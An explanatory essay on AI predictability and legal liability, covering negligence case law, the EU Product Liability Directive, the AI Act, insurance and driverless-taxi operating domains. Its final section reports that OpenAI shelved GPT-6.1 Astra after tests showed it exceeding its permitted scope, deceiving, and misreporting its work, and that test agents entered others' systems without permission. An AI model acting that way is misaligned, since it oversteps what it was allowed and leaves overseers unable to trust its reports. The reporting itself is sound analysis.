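Courts do not require the particular accident to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the boy's claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play. By the same reasoning, a company that knows how often its AI system fails can foresee the harm.

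People who use such a system are in a different position. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Andrew Selbst (2020) argues that a doctor or other professional often cannot tell when an AI tool is wrong. A court may then find that the doctor acted reasonably in following it, in which case the injured patient gets nothing from the doctor. This is the strongest argument for Zhou and colleagues' claim.

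In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake without asking whether anyone could have predicted it. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out such refunds after travel.

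Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt won by proving negligence, but the tribunal did not examine how often the chatbot erred or on which questions. It was enough that the airline had given him wrong information that he reasonably relied on. The decision does not bind other courts, and a more complicated case might need more evidence about the system.

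### How a forecast can enlarge the duty of care

Suppose a company sells a home heating controller whose AI program runs on the company's own servers. On a cold night the program makes 1,000 decisions. Ten are errors, each of which lets a pipe freeze and causes €300 of damage. An engineer can check a decision for €5 and always catches an error. Checking every decision would cost €5,000 and prevent only €3,000 of damage, so a court might well find it reasonable not to check.

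American lawyers know this comparison as the Hand formula, after a judge who set it out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. For a decision picked at random, P × L is 0.01 × €300 = €3, which is less than the €5 check. European courts seldom use the formula itself, but they also weigh the cost of precautions against the risk.

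Now suppose the company obtains an assessor that flags 100 of the decisions, including eight of the ten errors. For a flagged decision, P × L is 0.08 × €300 = €24, well above the cost of a check. Checking all the flagged decisions costs €500 and prevents €2,400 of damage, so a company that ignored the flags would probably be negligent. For each of the other 900 decisions, P × L is about €0.67, so leaving them unchecked is still reasonable.

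Using the assessor has given the company a duty it did not have before. Without the assessor, the company pays nothing and households bear €3,000 of damage. With it, the company spends €500 a night, plus the price of the assessor, so a company that considers only its own costs would rather not know which decisions are risky.

Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what the company should have found out. The economist Steven Shavell's model in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) suggests that how well negligence rules work depends on whether courts ask that question. In the example, if the assessor costs less than €1,900 a night, buying it and checking the flags costs less than the damage it prevents, so a court could treat the failure to buy it as careless. Zhou and colleagues' demanding test of foreseeability would have a similar effect. But someone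 would have to show that a suitable assessor was available and would have worked, which would be hard for a household with a burst pipe.

### Defects in software that keeps learning

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so a publisher is not liable under these rules for bad advice in an e-book. Courts may have to decide how that exception applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since the chatbot is software but its answer looks like information.

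Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but mainly for how people will use the product, including some misuse.

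The directive's introductory recitals guide courts in interpreting its articles. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A company would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that it did not expect what its system did.

Accurate warnings will not always protect a company. Under Recital 31, a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A heating company that knows its program fails below −15°C could say so in the manual, which would affect the safety people are entitled to expect. But the company can easily foresee that customers will leave the heating on in a cold spell. It would be better protected if it built in a reject rule that hands control to an ordinary thermostat below that temperature. Predictability helps here because it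 lets the company prevent the damage.

The directive is less clear on whether a single error makes a system defective if the system is very safe on average. *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld, 2017) argues that American courts should judge a self-driving car's design by the safety record of the whole fleet, since all the cars run the same software. On that view, a crash does not prove a defect if the fleet is safe enough, and a manufacturer can protect itself by improving average performance. A European court that followed recital 32 closely might instead focus on the unexpected manoeuvre that caused the crash. The directive's articles allow both approaches.

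### Proving a defect that nobody can explain

Claimants still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With an AI system, that could mean explaining a decision that its own developers do not understand. The directive makes their task easier in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to do so.
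- It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once someone has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

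The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The household with the burst pipe could use the controller's records to show that the controller cut the heating on a freezing night, without having to explain how the program came to do so. Under Article 10, the difficulty of proving a case can work in the victim's favour, whereas Zhou and colleagues feared that unpredictable systems would leave victims unable to prove theirs.

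The rules will vary between countries. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions of the last presumption, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). In Germany, courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains, and a special procedure allows secrets such as source code and training data to be examined without initially being shown to the other side.

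### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company can avoid liability under Article 11 if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew, so a company that chose not to test its system cannot use this defence if a published method would have revealed the problem.

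The relevant period can also extend well past launch. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and recital 52 refers to the state of knowledge during that period. A defect that nobody could find in 2027 may be easy to find by 2029, and the company may then lose the defence for a system it still runs.

The defence also concerns the defect, not the particular accident. The heating company cannot say which ten decisions will be wrong, but it knows that about ten will be. If that error rate makes the controller unsafe, the company knows of the defect. The defence therefore seems to protect companies mainly from liability for failures that nobody knew how to look for, and to do little for a company whose system has a known error rate but unpredictable individual errors. Courts have not yet tested this reading on an AI system.

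Under Article 18, member states can limit the defence by keeping existing rules that make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can also introduce new rules of this kind, but these must be limited to specific types of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A state proposing a new rule must also notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

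Most states that have made their choice known are keeping the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions, as Germany does for genetically engineered products. Finland has long excluded the defence, and its draft law still does. The same AI defect could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

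### The start date and the national laws

The new directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before then. The directive as first published said "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

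An AI system that was on sale before the new rules may come under them later if it is substantially modified. Recital 40 treats such a product as newly supplied at the time of the change, even if the change comes from an update or from the system's own learning. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or makes the product more hazardous. As with the FDA's change plans, a company benefits from having predicted how its product will change.

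Each member state had to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve other states had prepared drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. An Eversheds Sutherland article dated 3 November listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Freeman and colleagues agree with Reed Smith that Lithuania had finished too. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had said it would meet the deadline.

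If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there normally cannot rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments rather than private parties. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Britain is considering a similar change. The Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability law, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

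### Whether strict liability rewards prediction

If the heating company is strictly liable for every error, it must pay for the damage whether or not checking would have been reasonable. The table compares the two rules for one night, excluding the price of the assessor. It assumes that courts treat every error as a defect and that every household claims.

| Rule | Assessor | Company pays for checks | Company pays in compensation | Households bear |
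|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | €0 | €0 | €3,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | €500 | €0 | €600 |
| Strict liability | No | €0 | €3,000 | €0 |
| Strict liability | Yes | €500 | €600 | €0 |

The assessor costs the company €500 under negligence but saves it €1,900 under strict liability. That €1,900 is also the total saving for everyone involved. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to find out where that harm will occur. This is the standard economic argument for strict liability, and Shavell's model supports it.

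In practice, not every household will claim and win. If a share q does, the assessor saves the company 2,400q − 500 euros, which is positive only if q is above about 21%. This threshold rises once the company has to pay for the assessor. The presumptions and disclosure rules make claims easier to win, which helps victims and also gives the company a stronger reason to predict its own failures.

However, a court can order a company to disclose any record it keeps of the decisions its assessor flagged, and that record may show that the company knew about a dangerous pattern. A company that never made such forecasts has no such record to disclose. This gives companies some reason not to make forecasts, though probably a weak one, because the claimant can use the presumptions instead and the company would go on paying for accidents it could have prevented.

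Strict liability also gives a company reason to improve average performance. If a new version of the program made only two errors a night, the company would owe €600 without an assessor or checks. That is €500 less than it pays with the old program and the assessor. The rule lets the company choose the cheaper option and does not put predictability first.

### Consistent performance under the AI Act

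The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates systems before they cause harm. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

Consistency is a different requirement from predictability. A system that is right 95% of the time, year after year, performs consistently even if nobody can foresee its errors. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but this figure can be an average. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring predictability, because the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. For a form reader that can only read print, that would mean warning the office using it about handwriting.

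These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending package moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the package as having thinned the Act. The delay also affects liability, because once Article 15 applies, a claimant may be able to establish a presumption of defect by showing that a system breached it. Claimants will be unable to use this route for nearly all of the first year of the new liability rules, and for longer where the August 2028 date applies.

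### What insurers need to predict

Strict liability can make a company pay for failures that it could not prevent, so companies will want insurance. An insurer needs a dependable estimate of how many decisions will go wrong and how much those failures will cost, but it does not need to know which decisions they will be. The print-only and erratic form readers make the same number of errors, so if nobody checks the forms, an insurer can charge the same premium for both.

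Errors that happen together are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €300,000 claim in a given year. It expects to pay €3 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total stays below €5 million in about 97 years out of 100. But if all the companies use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €300 million in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could cover the second risk at an ordinary price, particularly for a model too new to have a record of losses.

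Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause that excludes almost any use of AI from certain liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

Others have begun to sell specialised cover. In 2025 Armilla, a company that tests AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than expected. For example, it might cover losses from a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received would not trigger a payment. This kind of insurance depends on predicting a system's average performance, which testing makes possible without forecasting how the system will do on individual tasks.

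European lawmakers do not yet know whether companies will be able to get enough product liability insurance. The Commission must report on its availability by December 2030. The Bundestag has asked the German government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, who can be liable in the manufacturer's place.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, damage to people's property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. In a larger example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, and the new rules do not change that. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses either. Victims in all these cases need another basis for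 a claim, such as contract or negligence, where a company may still benefit from not knowing about its system's failures.

Harm during testing can also fall outside the directive, because a company is not liable under it before placing the product on the market or putting it into service. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have made this gap more pressing (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026).

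In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap by covering claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

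Scholars disagree about strict liability as well. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott argues that once an automated system is safer than a person, courts should judge it by negligence instead. Human drivers usually do not pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. If the maker of a safer automated driver has to pay for every such accident, fewer people may get the safer driver. This argument favors putting performance first, and it is strongest when accidents are already rare and nobody could predict the ones that remain. It is weaker for the heating company, which could prevent most of the damage with a €500 check. Under negligence, the company has a reason not to find out where to look.

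## Driverless taxis confined to conditions they can handle

A heating company whose program fails below −15°C can switch to an ordinary thermostat on colder nights. Driverless taxi companies similarly limit their cars to streets, speeds and weather they can handle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, chose to operate on only a small fraction of the world's roads so that its cars could drive there without a human driver. Tesla instead began with a car that would drive almost anywhere but needed a person to watch it.

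### What an operational design domain is

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. These can include particular streets, a top speed, kinds of weather and hours of the day. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the idea to grade automated cars. A Level 4 car does all the driving without needing a person, but only inside its domain. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which could drive itself wherever a person could. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, which means it steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays responsible.

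A Level 4 car also has to cope with leaving its domain, or operating range. If thick fog comes down or a sensor fails, the car must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. Most trips don't require this, because the taxi app has a reject rule that rejects any destination outside the service area.

One of the six imaginary cars failed in fog, so its domain would exclude fog. Nobody has to forecast each journey. Inside the domain, crashes are so rare that a forecast of "safe arrival" is almost always right. At the rate Waymo reports, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of a crash that injures someone. Most of this predictability therefore comes from high performance, as people who put performance first would expect. But Waymo achieves that performance partly by excluding conditions its cars may not handle, which reduces coverage.

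### How Waymo widened its domain

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its annual driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026).

Expansion has since sped up. In February 2026 Waymo entered Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas, but it let in only a limited number of riders at first (WLRN, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, by Lambert's count (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square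 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

A company can also shrink the domain in which its cars operate. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because its cars needed to handle construction sites better. *Data*, a news report from Arizona, found no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in the Phoenix records. In Phoenix, at least, Waymo seems to have acted because it foresaw a problem, rather than in response to a crash there.

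However, a company can expand into new conditions before it has much evidence of how safely its cars drive in them. Waymo's published crash comparison covers five areas, none of which gets much snow. The company opened in Denver in September 2026, and the existing data provide little evidence of how safe its taxis will be there in winter.

### Tesla's move towards zones

Tesla's software works on most American roads, and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that a car confined to a mapped area is not really self-driving. Customers have driven more than 16 billion kilometres using the software, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news report. That is over 35 times Waymo's driverless total, although a person was supervising the Teslas.

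When Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it set limits much like Waymo's. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Robotaxi is heading to five new cities in the U.S* explains that a car could not enter a freeway with the driver's seat empty. A year later, Tesla offered rides across the Austin area without an employee in the car to monitor it, using roughly 50 cars while Waymo had more than 250, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

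By October 2026 Tesla's taxis operated in parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoided highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still required a safety driver. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's taxi zones. Tesla has also extended its taxis' operating hours. In September they ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and since 11 November those in Dallas have run all night.

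The two fleets are now closer in size, at least by registration. Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on its register of driverless cars on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car may not be carrying riders. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo runs more than 4,000 taxis in 15 cities nationally. Tesla, too, now limits its driverless cars to a defined set of conditions.

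### How often Waymo's cars crash

According to Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. The figures include all crashes regardless of fault, and a Waymo car can do little about a driver behind it who fails to stop.

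The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied them to 56.7 million miles of driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

Teoh and colleagues offer a more independent check. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and have submitted their study to a journal. Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The three researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person might have called the police in 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (Carrier Management, 2026), or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

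| Source | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, at junctions | 96% | 87–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–76% |

Kusano and colleagues published their range. The other three are estimated from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they understate the uncertainty. The range for serious injuries is wide because it rests on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had 58. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

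The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Even if these adjustments made the human rate double its true value, Waymo's injury rate would still be 64% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers also found 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference varied by city, with police-reportable crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. ConsumerAffairs notes that the rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

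A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. The comparison with recent models answers much of some critics' objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average vehicle mainly shows the value of automatic braking.

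### No comparable record for Tesla

Nobody has published a comparison of this quality for Tesla's taxis. The IIHS researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it was the only company with usable mileage figures. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla has also blacked out much of its crash reports, so outsiders can't judge which crashes were serious.

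Tesla's first safety report on the taxis covers 5 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles) up to 18 October 2026. It lists no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance. If the count and the estimate are right, the taxis' true injury rate could be anywhere from zero to about 40% of the human rate, and their airbag crash rate could be as high as 92% of the human rate. Waymo's cars would have about two injury crashes over this distance, so it is too short to show which fleet is safer.

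Earlier figures looked much worse. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, mostly with monitors aboard. The headline compares every contact Tesla reported with a narrower count of crashes by human drivers. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, about three of the 14 were, which is close to the human rate. Tesla's share is probably higher, because the federal government stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025. The monitors may also have prevented other crashes.

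### Failures inside the domain

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. Waymo had approved its cars for the streets, speeds and weather involved. Austin's school district had counted 19 cases by the end of November, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the same software, and the district later reported more violations. Nobody was hurt. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while the buses were running, but Waymo declined.

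That request was, in effect, for a narrower domain. Once the pattern was known, anyone could foresee when the cars were likely to make mistakes, and a reject rule based on school hours would have prevented most of the violations. It would also have taken taxis off the road at busy times. Waymo chose to keep the taxis running at those times and fix the software, so even a company that depends on predictability does not always put it first.

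On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company later said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

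A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have predicted success, because the problem arose only when hundreds of cars needed help from the same few people. A domain describes the conditions around a single car, so it can miss failures that depend on the whole fleet. Crash statistics miss most of these failures too, since a stationary taxi may block an ambulance without touching anything. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

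Some crashes inside the domain are weaker evidence about foresight, because no definition of a domain can rule out other people's mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked hard. Federal investigators opened an inquiry. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove away.

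### The cost of waiting for better cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how many road deaths might result from waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared three policies, which would allow the cars to be sold to the public once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, as measured by road deaths. Since nobody knew how quickly the cars would arrive, spread and improve, the researchers ran their model under 500 sets of assumptions, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

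Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all cases, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over 30 years it was never worse, and in some cases it saved more than half a million.

These numbers are surprisingly large for a car that is only 10% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 deaths on American roads in 2015. If such cars had replaced every human driver at once, they would have prevented 3,520 deaths a year, or about 53,000 over 15 years. The larger savings require the cars to become much more than 10% safer. In the model, early release puts more cars on the road sooner, and experience there helps them improve faster.

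Waymo's record gives only weak support for that last step. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At 271.3 million miles, the figure is 82%, so the advantage hardly changed as total mileage grew 38-fold. However, Waymo moved into new cities and busier districts over the same period, so its cars may have improved just enough to offset the harder driving.

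The model also assumed that early crashes would not turn people against the cars, but two crashes count against this. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a woman in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both programmes. Part of Cruise's failure was that it did not at first tell regulators clearly about the dragging.

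A rough calculation shows why this assumption matters. If cars that are 10% safer take over 1% of driving, they prevent about 35 of 35,200 deaths a year. But if a scandal delays by one year cars that are 80% safer and would have done 10% of driving, about 2,800 more people die, as many as the early cars would save in 80 years. Early release is still the better policy if it speeds up improvement enough or if scandals are unlikely, so the choice depends on how the public reacts as well as on the cars.

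So far the reaction to Waymo has been mild by comparison. After its cars killed animals in San Francisco, a city supervisor called for residents to vote on whether the cars could operate, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. But Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, a period that included the school-bus recall and the power cut.

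Kalra and Groves modeled a car with one level of safety, which a policy either releases or holds back. They did not examine the option Waymo took, in which a company releases the car only on streets where it is already much safer than people. Waymo's own injury figures pass the 75% bar in the places it serves, but that bar was for deaths, and the IIHS figure for all reportable crashes falls short of it. The company has also been learning from real traffic since 2020, without waiting until its cars could drive everywhere.

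### Adoption and the roads left out

A well-chosen domain seems to be necessary for running taxis without drivers today, since Tesla ended up with one as well as Waymo. It does not by itself explain Waymo's growth, because Cruise also kept to a limited area and still failed. It also does not guarantee that a city will want driverless taxis. Some large cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo, and Infobae reports that officials there cite traffic disruption and lost driving jobs, which a low crash rate does not address.

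People also adopt some systems that are not confined to specified conditions. Far more people use Tesla's supervised software than could ride in its taxis, even though nobody can predict which junction it will get wrong. A person checks the software's work, as with coding assistants, but a driver may have only a second to do it.

Waymo's caution leaves people outside its domain at greater risk of injury. On the streets it serves, each million miles driven by its cars instead of human drivers means about three fewer injury crashes. If Waymo could have driven another 100 million miles on similar streets but held back, the delay led to about 310 more injury crashes. That is a good reason to widen a domain as soon as the evidence allows. But Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's entire driverless record equals less than a hundredth of one percent of that. Much of the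 rest is on freeways, on rural roads or in snow, where nobody has measured how safe its cars would be. The saving of three crashes per million miles may not hold on those roads, and measuring the saving there would require driving on some of them first.

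## Two decisions in 2026 to hold back a capable system

Waymo keeps its taxis inside their operating range by refusing trips that would leave it. An AI agent that works on a computer is harder to confine, because it chooses its own next step and may be able to reach files, websites and other people's systems. Its developer gives it an authorised scope, which sets the actions it may take and the targets it may act on, and relies partly on the agent to stay within it. Zhou and colleagues argue that people cannot control a system unless they can foresee what it will do. In 2026 two companies gave related reasons for holding back a capable system. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, and Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons.

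### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to complete difficult tasks with little human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

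Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model did improve on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be related to the trouble staying within scope, because an agent that keeps trying after the obvious methods fail will finish more tasks but will also have more chances to try something nobody authorised. Jain said that safety decisions generally involve a trade-off.

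OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Jain's explanation did not include failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of it.

OpenAI had recent reasons for caution. Over the summer, test versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, not GPT-6.1 Astra, went outside its limits during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

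### What the delay cost

On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it performs similarly to Astra and is much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better flagship model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so any commercial damage does not seem to have been severe.

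It is less clear that the delay solved the problem. In its safety report on the new model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting its work (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That resembles one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The comparison is with the older GPT-6 Astra, however, so the new model may still be more candid than the one OpenAI shelved.

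OpenAI also resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. That safeguard limits what an agent can do without requiring anyone to predict what it will try.

### Why control also needs compliance

Like the hopeless form reader, an agent that exceeds its scope on every task is perfectly predictable but unfit for use. Control therefore also requires compliance, meaning that the system stays within the limits people set.

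Safety and predictability can even move in opposite directions. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A forecaster who knew only the 48% rate would have a Brier score of 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, which is hardly better than always forecasting 50%. So an agent that always overreaches becomes safer but harder to predict if retraining reduces its rate to 50%. Reducing the rate from 48% to zero improves both safety and predictability.

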